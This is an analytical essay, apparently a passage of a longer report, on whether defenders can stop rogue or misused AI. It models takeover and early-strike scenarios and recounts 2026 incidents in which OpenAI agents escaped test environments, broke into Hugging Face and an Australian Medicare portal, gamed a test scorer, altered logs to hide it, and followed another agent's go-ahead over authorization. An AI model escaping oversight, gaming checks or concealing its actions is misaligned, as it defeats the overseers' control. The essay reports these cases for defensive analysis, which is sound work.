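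An attack in a single domain is enough for takeover only if every step succeeds and defenders cannot recover afterward. A biological attacker needs knowledge, materials, laboratory skill, a release and then sustained spread, and failure at any of these steps can stop the attack. The attacker can choose among several routes, but each step a route cannot avoid gives defenders a chance to stop it. Mass death would also not be enough for takeover, because an AI system that killed the people who run its power supply would need something to replace them.

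Layered defense takes advantage of those unavoidable steps. A report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, proposes nine overlapping defenses against biological attacks at least ten times as severe as Covid-19. They would limit access to information and materials, detect warning signs and deter attackers. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report's lead author, Steph Guerra, calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". Guerra thinks AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

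Suppose there are four layers of defense against biological attacks: safeguards on AI models, DNA screening, early detection and clean air. If each independently stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and 100 attempts carry about a 1% chance of catastrophe. But the layers may not be independent. A scientist in a well-equipped laboratory may need neither a chatbot nor a DNA supplier, and so may bypass the first two layers. If only the other two remain, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and 100 such attempts carry about a 63% chance of catastrophe.

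Layers therefore have to be counted separately for each kind of attacker. According to ScholarPeer, RAND's analysts conclude that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual, but that a state program mostly has to be deterred. Ideologically driven groups are often easier to disrupt than to deter. A rogue AI might also be hard to deter, and it could avoid some of the early layers if it had human helpers or its own laboratory.

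The physical layers are the hardest to evade because they work the same way no matter who made the virus. They are also slow to install. The most difficult of RAND's nine defenses would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

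## Could trusted AI systems stop one that has escaped human control?

If an AI system escaped human control, companies and governments would use their own models to find it, cut off its resources and repair the damage. Optimists expect the defenders to win because they would have far more computing power and money. Pessimists reply that these advantages may not help against an opponent that strikes first, and that the defending systems might also be outside human control.

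### The case for the defenders

Yann LeCun made an early version of the optimistic argument in a 2016 Facebook post, which Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) quotes in full. LeCun imagined that somebody had built a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He proposed stopping it with a specialized AI "whose only expertise and purpose is to destroy the nasty AGI". He argued that, given equal computing power, the specialized AI would win because it could devote all its resources to the fight, while the AGI would also be trying to take over the world.

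LeCun labeled the post "not being really serious", and Muehlhauser left this part of it unanswered, but the point about focus has merit. If each side has 100 computers and the takeover occupies 40 of the AGI's, the specialist has 100 for the fight and the AGI has 60. But a specialist has to know what to attack. Muehlhauser objected that the people LeCun was criticizing feared systems with ordinary goals that harm people as a side effect, not malevolent ones, and nobody sends a specialist to attack a system that seems to be working well. The rogue system could also be the more focused side, since most of the world's AI systems are doing work unrelated to defense.

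LeCun's later comparison of good AI systems to police relies on numbers instead of focus. Law-abiding people would have more and better systems than criminals, as long as strong AI is widely available. LeCun also wants it widely available for a separate reason. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power in proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else.

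In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more careful version of the argument from resources. In his example, an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the other 99%. He treats those people as 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as that AI, then by symmetry all 100 parties end up with equal shares, so the AI still has 1%.

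This conclusion depends on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that works about as well. People "steal" a strategy by copying it. If the AI builds data centers, people can build them too, and their own AI systems can match its clever investments. The influence people gain has to be flexible, so that they can decide later what to do with it.

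The assumption is only that an unaligned AI's share of influence won't grow at everyone else's expense. Defenders could still fail to block some attacks, and the AI could do a great deal of harm.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* adds that humanity starts with all the power, so AI systems can take over only if people first lose some of it permanently by mistake. This is reassuring only if such mistakes are rare, and people might hand money, access or authority to an unaligned system because it seemed sensible at the time.

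### When copying does not work

Christiano described many ways the assumption could fail, and considered the difficulty of alignment the most important. If people can build capable AI systems but can't make those systems do what people intend, they have no trustworthy system to do the copying. Success in aligning one generation of AI might also not last, because each generation would have to help align the next.

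Human bodies are another weakness. A pathogen can kill people without damaging computers, so an AI could make threats that its opponents can't return in kind. Persuasion could also give it an advantage by changing what people want, though this may work better for some aims than for others. An AI that cares less about catastrophe than people do can take risks they would refuse, or bargain harder because it is more willing to carry out a threat. Separate AI systems might also cooperate more easily than rival governments.

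People also want things other than long-run influence. Suppose the AI spends all of its 1% on gaining influence, while people spend only a tenth of their 99%. The contest is then 1 against 9.9, and the AI can expect about 9% of the influence instead of 1%.

Another objection is that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An aligned AI that defers to its users would also inherit their mistakes, while an unaligned one would not. Christiano answers that people don't have to devise the strategy themselves. They can ask an aligned AI to gain resources while keeping people in control, and use other AI systems to help evaluate its proposals. This is plausible, but it makes alignment even more important, because people would be relying on plans they could not assess alone.

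Some of these failures are much worse than others. People lose part of the future if they spend too little on influence, but they could lose all of it in an attack that exploits human fragility.

### Why good systems might lose

Trusted AI systems might fail to stop one that has escaped human control, partly because destroying things is often easier than protecting them. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that powerful good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, in part for this reason. An AI that wanted to get rid of people would not need to govern them afterward. It could try to set off existing weapons, including nuclear ones, and defenders would have to keep all of them secure.

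Byrnes also expects people to distrust good AGIs too much to let them do what defense requires. A system able to stop a rogue AI anywhere would need access to many networks and machines. Refusing that access is reasonable when nobody can be sure the system is aligned, but the refusal still helps the rogue AI.

Finally, some limits apply only to the defender. A rogue AI can steal computing time, commit fraud and blackmail people, but a law-abiding defender needs the owner's consent to act on a machine and may have no authority in another country. Hugging Face had a mild version of this problem when safety filters blocked its investigation, while no usage policy restrained the attacking agents.

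Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The remaining options are drastic:

- forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI
- using friendly AGIs that people cannot correct to defend against bad ones
- building a massive defense system after a first catastrophe

Byrnes thinks governments and developers are unlikely to carry out any of these.

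The argument about destruction is the strongest of the three, because it would apply even if people trusted their AI systems completely. Distrust may be less of an obstacle than Byrnes supposes. Britain's Cyber Shield plan would let AI agents repair government networks without human intervention, though only on systems whose owners agree. Obeying the law also helps a defender, because it can openly raise money, hire staff and ask cloud companies to shut down a rogue's servers, whereas a rogue has to hide or deceive people to get similar help.

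In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, disputes the claim that good AIs will win because there are more good people. He argues that an owner's goodwill may not be enough to make an AGI behave well. He also argues that a majority of good AIs might lose, because a rogue AI could choose a form of attack that strongly favors the attacker. His main example is a biological weapon developed in secret and released all at once. Armies rarely use such weapons, largely because of the risk of infecting their own side, but that risk would not deter a rogue AI intent on eliminating humanity.

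The best reply to Bengio is that defenders might notice preparations for such an attack, and that a rogue AI would still need people to run its power supply. That need will weaken as robots improve, since Bengio points out that AI systems able to do physical work through robots would no longer depend on people.

Rogue systems would also have trouble trusting one another. If AI agents can find allies by sending messages, human overseers can read those messages or pose as allies. Many of the proposed ways for AI systems to coordinate would help the people trying to control them.

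These replies suggest that a rogue AI would have to do something detectable before it could do irreversible harm, but none of them proves that the defenders would win. A participant in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, an online discussion of LeCun's views, likewise thought the key disagreement was about how much warning people will get.

### Gradual takeover and early strike

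A rogue AI could try to take over in two different ways. In a gradual takeover, it behaves well while companies and governments come to depend on it, and acts only once it is strong enough to win. It would not need superhuman intelligence. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give the systems the advantage if they coordinated.

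In an early strike, a much weaker system attacks during or soon after its development, while its chances are still poor. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains why a system might attack then instead of waiting to grow stronger. A system that expects people to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. A system might also be overconfident, or want something short of world takeover. The article quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months can't wait until it is sure of winning.

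Two quantities help to compare these scenarios: the share of resources that defenders hold at the start, and the delay before they detect the rogue. For a gradual takeover, a simple model is

rogue's share ÷ defenders' share = starting ratio × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The doubling time is how long the rogue AI takes to double its resources relative to the defenders'. The table uses one month for illustration and gives the rogue's share of all resources at detection.

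| Delay before detection | Defenders start with 99.99% | Defenders start with 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02% | 2% |
| 6 months | 0.6% | 39% |
| 12 months | 29% | 98% |

Defenders who start with a 99.99% share still have an overwhelming advantage if they notice the rogue AI within six months, but they may not if they take a year. Cutting the rogue AI's starting share from 1% to 0.01% gives the defenders less than seven extra months, so they need to detect it early even if they start with a huge advantage.

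Under the strategy-stealing assumption, the rogue's relative share never doubles, because defenders copy whatever works and both sides grow at the same rate. A rogue that starts with 0.01% still has 0.01% a year later. Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists about gradual takeover is therefore about how fast the rogue's share would grow. The model leaves out how much of their share defenders would actually use for defense. Defenders would also still have to remove the rogue after detecting it.

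For an early strike, the delay matters far more than the share of resources. If detection is equally likely at every moment, then

chance of striking before detection = e^(−preparation time ÷ average delay)

Suppose the strike takes two days of preparation that defenders could detect. If detection takes a week on average, the rogue has a 75% chance of striking first. An average delay of one day cuts that to 14%, and six hours to about 0.03%. Even the one-day figure would be uncomfortable if many systems tried, since ten independent attempts would give a 77% chance that at least one went undetected until the strike. (The strike itself could still fail.)

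The defenders' share does not appear in this formula because a decisive strike would end the contest before they could use most of their resources. Those resources help only if the defenders use them beforehand, on monitoring or on protections that work without warning, such as clean air in buildings.

### How long the 2026 escapes went unnoticed

Several AI agents reached outside systems without permission in 2026, and these cases give some real figures for the delay. The largest was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the trouble began during training two months before the break-in. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service, and by May 26 agents had used the same service to reach the internet, both of which OpenAI had meant to prevent.

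Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An internal team noticed this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not learn how significant it was. In early July the agents used a service so heavily that it crashed. The repairs happened to erase the agents' improvised message board, and OpenAI resumed testing. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and internet access again, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

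Hugging Face detected the intruder before OpenAI knew of any problem outside its own network. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on July 19, over unusual activity in its own systems, where agents had meanwhile gained control of a research cluster. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

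The Australian case had fewer consequences but took much longer to come to light. On June 19 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal. It retrieved public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It waited until September 10 to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first read the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

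| What the agents reached | Who noticed | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access from inside OpenAI | An internal OpenAI team | About two weeks after the first note | Repairs in July, which agents got around within days |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, using AI-assisted monitoring | Five days at most | Hugging Face removed the intruder and replaced credentials |
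| OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's security monitoring | About six days | OpenAI began stopping the test runs |
| Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Up to 54 days | No intervention on record |

Services Australia learned of its breach after 84 days. OpenAI had documented the breach at least 29 days earlier but had not told the agency, so better detection would not have shortened that part of the delay.

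Other incidents also came to light slowly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of the four incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI already had AI monitors that might have caught the agents earlier. The monitors read its models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that the model attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often in the same kind of test when it ran with the instructions and software of the public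 ChatGPT.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the early-strike model, cutting the delay from six days to a few hours would make the rogue AI's success very unlikely instead of likely. The rule would have this effect only if the monitor detects the danger and staff comply.

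### Would a stronger system be as easy to catch?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not trying to take over anything. Two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and reasoning, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and found that 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

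METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a cybersecurity test's automated scorer worked, so that they could keep it from detecting that they had cheated. Early reports said the agents were after the test's answers, but METR and Redwood found that they could already produce answers. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check the agents were trying to evade.

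In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word "rogue" and says that the agent did what people had asked of it and found a way to cheat. That fairly describes the agents' goal but understates what they did to reach it. METR and Redwood found that the agents put a large effort into altering the logs of their own actions. If models will hide their behavior to get a better test score, defenders can't assume that only a system with ambitious goals would do so.

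In other respects, these agents were easy for a monitor to catch. They crashed a service that OpenAI depended on, discussed their plans in readable text, and got in one another's way. A more capable system might do none of this and might learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. OpenAI could also stop the agents by ending test runs that it controlled. If a model had copied itself to computers around the world, defenders would have to find every copy. The published accounts of these incidents do not describe any defender having to do that.

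The recorded delays probably understate the average, because they exclude escapes that nobody has found. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only by searching through old runs. If the agent had left fewer traces, or if OpenAI had not searched, the case might never have entered the public record.

The incidents give some support to the prediction in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* that people may see clumsy threats before overwhelming ones. Defenders have already learned from these incidents. Hugging Face, for example, changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. But if the clumsy failures stop, the cause could be either better defenses or newer systems that are better at hiding, and outside observers would struggle to tell which.

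### Can people trust the defenders?

A defensive AI needs some things a rogue AI would want, such as access to security records and the power to shut down other systems. If the defender is misaligned, giving it those powers makes the problem worse. Bengio's point about owners applies here too, since a government with good intentions can still deploy a system that does not share them. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in which its agents misbehaved, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

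How much freedom to give a defending AI depends on how reliable it is. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a rogue AI launches a catastrophic attack. A defender that has to wait for human approval stops 60% of such attacks, and one that can act immediately stops 95%. Letting the defender act immediately therefore cuts the yearly chance of a successful attack from 4% to 0.5%. That freedom is worth granting only if it adds less than 3.5 percentage points to the yearly chance that the defender itself causes a catastrophe. Nobody can yet measure that added risk for a powerful system.

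Having several defenders check one another helps much less if they are similar. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, three monitors all miss the same action only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the figure is still 10%. If half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw they all share, about 5% of dangerous actions get past all three, and adding more monitors with that flaw can't push the figure below 5%.

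Systems built from the same model could share such flaws because they had the same training. They could also lead one another to misbehave. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognized that running code on the company's systems was unauthorized, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and is now training its models to reject unauthorized instructions. A defensive agent built from the same model might have accepted the same go-ahead.

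Some agents, though, read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These cases suggest that copies of a model can sometimes restrain one another, but the refusals did not stop the attack. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but they may not all have objected to it, since some may never have had the chance to join.

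OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be independent of one another. One way to achieve this is to use models from different developers, as Hugging Face did without planning to when it used a Chinese open-weight model to analyze an attack by OpenAI's agents. Models from different companies may still share weaknesses, because their developers use similar methods and train on much of the same public text. Simple controls such as physically disconnecting a network add a kind of independence that a second model can't, because they contain no model that an AI could persuade.

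Independence may mean accepting a less capable defender, since only a few companies make frontier models. This matters less when the defender's job is narrow. The small model alias2-mini protected simple test networks as well as a frontier model did, but it failed on a larger network.

People can also limit how much trust a defender needs. A monitor that can only raise alarms can do little harm beyond staying silent or raising false ones. OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which requires more trust, but staff can usually reverse a mistaken shutdown of the company's own research. A system with the power to pursue a rogue AI through other people's computers would need to be far more reliable. Byrnes's argument is hardest to answer here, because the most capable rogues may be the ones that weak or tightly restricted defenders can't stop.

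## How long does a head start for defenders last?

A new AI capability usually reaches one or a few developers first and then spreads to everyone else. In October 2026, the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. That is long enough to fix a lot of software that updates automatically, but far too short to replace the equipment in a hospital or a water plant. The value of a head start therefore depends on both how long it lasts and how fast defenders can make changes.

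### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner named this period the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. The buffer begins when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available.

Toner expects every such buffer to run out, because matching any fixed level of performance gets much cheaper each year, even as training the best model gets more expensive. Suppose it first costs $100 million to train a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, and that the cost falls tenfold each year. After three years it is $100,000, and a government that once had to watch a handful of companies has to watch thousands of buyers. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less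 uranium, until inspectors have to check anyone with a large plot of land.

Companies and governments can lengthen the buffer by holding back open versions of a new model for some months, and Toner favors limited delays of this kind. They can also forecast better, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner judged that forecasts that AI would help novices make known pathogens were already clear enough in 2025 to start work on defenses. The later trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from that year's models, which suggests that this buffer began well before the danger arrived. But a buffer of two or three years would be too short for the slowest of RAND's nine biological defenses, which would take more than four years.

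Defenders can use the head start for what *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Some measures make a harmful use less likely, some stop it from doing damage, and some limit the damage afterward. Against an attack on a hospital, these could be the threat of prosecution, a well-secured network, and paper records that let doctors keep working. Of these, only network security has much to do with AI. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on which AI systems exist and who has them, since such controls become harder to enforce as the number of developers grows, and they block good uses along with bad ones.

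Toner limits the argument to misuse and doubts that adaptation would work as well against AI takeover. A head start helps only against an attacker who is behind, so if the newest frontier model escapes control, defenders have nothing more capable to use against it. Toner is also pessimistic about misuse if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

### The gap between closed and open models

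Researchers measure the gap by taking a new open-weight model, finding the earlier closed model that performed about equally well, and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the method and results of the UK institute AISI, and *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates.

| Source and date | Ability tested | Lag of open models |
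|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

These figures show no steady trend. AISI's estimate fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose by a month. The newest cyber figure is at the long end of AISI's range, but the two groups use different tests, so the gap may not have grown since July.

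The length of the head start also depends on the kind of task. On short tasks, AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a long, multi-step attack, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because there are fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

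A single figure for the head start can hide differences between defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American assessment from July of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company, in one of ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. But when the assessors gave Kimi K3 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, it never managed to run code of its own choosing. The strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. The head start was nearly over for weakly defended companies, but browser makers still had some of theirs left.

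By the time a head start ends, the same capability also tends to cost less. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro.

An open model that trails the frontier can still be good enough to attack slow defenders. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. The delay between publishing a fix and delivering it determines how long such attacks can work, however far ahead the best closed model is.

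For most defenders, the head start is shorter than the gap between models, because it begins only when they get access. About 50 organizations had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, counting Project Glasswing's twelve launch partners and more than 40 others that maintain critical software. About 150 more got access in June. If an open model had matched Mythos Preview in October, the first group would have had a head start of six months, the second about four, and everyone else none. Theft of a model or illegal resale of access to it could end the head start early.

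### What six months is worth

The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Suppose defenders remove half of their remaining weaknesses every h months, and the head start lasts L months. When attackers catch up, the share of weaknesses left is

share left = 2^(−L ÷ h)

The defenders keep working after that, but attackers can exploit each remaining weakness until the defenders fix it. The last column shows the average length of this exposure across all the original weaknesses, including those that defenders fixed in time.

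| Defender | Head start (L) | Time to halve weaknesses (h) | Share left | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 6 months | 3 months | 25% | 1 month |
| Software company, shorter head start | 2 months | 3 months | 63% | 3 months |
| Hospital or industrial equipment | 6 months | 24 months | 84% | 29 months |

The share left depends only on the ratio of L to h, so doubling the defenders' speed helps as much as doubling their head start. The software company needs ten months to get down to 10%. The hospital would need more than six and a half years, which is far longer than any estimate of the gap between models. For such organizations, delaying a model's release by a few months achieves little unless they also replace equipment faster or keep intruders away from it.

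The formula favors defenders in some ways. People tend to fix the easy weaknesses first, so the pace of fixes is likely to slow. Each new frontier model may also expose unknown weaknesses, which starts another race before the last one has finished. And if an attacker needs only one weakness, cutting the number from 1,000 to 250 may not prevent any break-ins.

### Replacing vulnerable encryption

Encryption is an example of slow repair. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use." Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat." The NSA still urged operators of classified and military networks to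 speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption and digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers). In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI and four other companies supported the guidance.

The agencies did not name the affected algorithms, which helps preserve the head start, but a public warning still gives attackers hints. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for with the ones it still accepts as a stopgap. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of today's internet traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Ryan Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident of this because the NSA's older guidance had already specified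 the same larger alternatives. Nobody with inside knowledge has publicly said whether Valsorda's inference is correct.

Much of the repair is easy. Cloudflare reports that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already has post-quantum protection (Croucher, 2026, *America has a digital asbestos problem*). Hardware is the hard part. Many machines check that an update comes from their maker, and some makers build that check into a chip, so changing the check's algorithm means replacing the chip or the whole device. CISA has warned that controls for power grids and water plants may be among the last systems to switch. The communications units in connected cars typically stay in service for 10 to 15 years and have little room for upgrades.

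Official timetables for the migration span years. An executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to protect encryption key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031, and to complete the migration by 2035. Croucher notes that hospitals, utilities and banks got planning help but no equivalent deadlines. In a preliminary 2024 estimate, the White House put the cost for priority federal systems at about $7.1 billion over a decade, excluding national security systems. Britain wants its most important migration work done by January 1, 2031.

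Such deadlines can slip by years. Hurst recalls that the US government told agencies to adopt DNSSEC, which uses digital signatures to protect internet address lookups, by December 2009. Nearly seventeen years later, public scans still find federal domains without it.

A head start also protects less in encryption than in the halving example, because an upgrade can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital sends records that should stay private for 20 years, upgrades its encryption in 2030, and an attack on the old encryption becomes practical in 2032. Anyone who copied the hospital's traffic before 2030 can then read it, even though the hospital upgraded two years before the attack was practical.

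A device that accepts both old and new digital signatures is still exposed to anyone who can forge the old kind. Adding the new kind prepares the device for the change but doesn't protect it until it stops accepting the old kind. An organization that has done 90% of this work may therefore be much less than 90% safer.

The replacement algorithms might need replacing too. According to Croucher, two days before the agencies' statement, Anthropic released AI-assisted results on how a quantum computer might in theory attack the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the work has no practical consequences for today's systems but lowers its long-term confidence in that kind of mathematics. NIST (2026), the American agency that sets the standards, remains confident in them and wants organizations to move to them faster. Hurst advises building systems in which operators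 can change algorithms again without an outage, and asking about this before buying hardware. This would add little to the cost of the purchase and would shorten the next repair, whichever algorithm fails.

### Who should get the best models first?

Developers can give defenders a head start only by keeping a capability from attackers for a while, which is hard to do without also keeping it from many defenders. The main example of releasing a capability to vetted defenders first is Project Glasswing, whose members disclosed far more flaws after getting access. The best argument for this approach is that a developer can't reverse an open release but can ban users of a closed model or add safeguards to it later.

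In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that restricting access to AI cyber capabilities makes people less safe. Saxe points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check before release. Attackers have less use for closed models, where dedicated teams can monitor and block them, and they can remove the safeguards from open models that are only a few months behind. On this view, holding back a closed model does little to hinder attackers and leaves most defenders with worse tools. Saxe would make the strongest cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

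Some of this has held up well. The NCSC found in November that attackers relied mostly on cheap open models and old weaknesses, although they also used resold access to commercial models, so monitoring does not keep all of them away. Saxe expects defenders to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing, but that looks weaker, since infrastructure operators were slow to take up the tools from DARPA's contest even when teams offered them. Saxe also wrote that no crisis had appeared, but that was in July, before the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

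Much of the disagreement arises because people have different weaknesses in mind. If Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, it can fix the flaw for all its customers, so giving Microsoft early access helps organizations that have never used the model. But Saxe is most concerned about problems such as exposed administrator pages, missing login checks and accounts with too many permissions. Each organization has to fix these on its own network, and giving a few large software makers early access doesn't help it do so. A sensible policy might give software makers access to the closed model first, then extend access to many more defenders after a few weeks or months, well before an open equivalent appears.

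The two sides are harder to reconcile on open-weight models. Saxe wants American companies to release stronger ones, even though attackers would benefit, because otherwise democracies would run much of their infrastructure on models under China's indirect control. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues more generally from his company's experience of defending itself with GLM-5.2 that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. In the halving example, that is the difference between an h of three months and an h of 24 months. Delangue's argument works for organizations that can use a new model at once, as Hugging Face did, but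 many organizations can't.

Whole countries can also lose access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

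Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defense, and that every country without a frontier developer depends on access that another government can withdraw within days. Most of these countries can't realistically build their own alternative, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems and the cost of keeping up with the leaders multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees, domestic computing capacity for running models, shared regional projects, open-weight models as a fallback, and steady work on training people and on basic security. They consider the danger a future one for now, since ordinary security failings still account for most successful break-ins.

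A country that can use only open-weight models gets each capability at the same time as criminals do, so its defenders have no head start. They still benefit from patches that foreign companies release. The best open models are now mostly Chinese, so an American restriction meant to keep a capability from adversaries can push allies toward the dependence on China that Saxe warns about.

### Putting AI to work on safety

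In a 2025 essay, *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a more ambitious use of the time available. Companies already use AI to make AI more capable, and Carlsmith wants them to direct a large share of that labor at making new systems safe, measuring how dangerous they are, and helping people hold back development when necessary. The best time to do this is when models can greatly speed up such work but can't yet overpower people, given the defenses in place. Carlsmith calls this range of capability a "sweet spot". AI labor could also widen it by strengthening outside defenses such as computer security, because a model would then have to be more capable to overpower people.

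The proposal requires people to judge the work. They can test whether a patch blocks an attack, but they may not be able to tell whether an AI system's alignment research is sound, and a misaligned system could do that research badly on purpose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because progress in safety is difficult to measure, especially if models hide their misbehavior.

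Faster AI research could also shorten the head start that the proposal depends on. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research everywhere, so that a six-month head start shrinks to three months. If the software company in the earlier example also works twice as fast, it still has 25% of its weaknesses left when attackers catch up. The hospital, which is waiting for new equipment, has 92% left instead of 84%. Chan and colleagues make the same point about institutions, which already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it. They warn that rapid progress could push governments into hasty or unenforceable rules, but add that it might also spur governments to act, and that AI forecasting could help them prepare.

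The head start would grow, however, if research sped up only at the leading company. If the leader doubled its pace and its followers did not, the gap would widen by a month every month. Defenders with access to the leader's models would have longer to prepare against criminals. But it would also take the leader much less time to build systems capable of escaping control, and a lead over criminals does not help against those.

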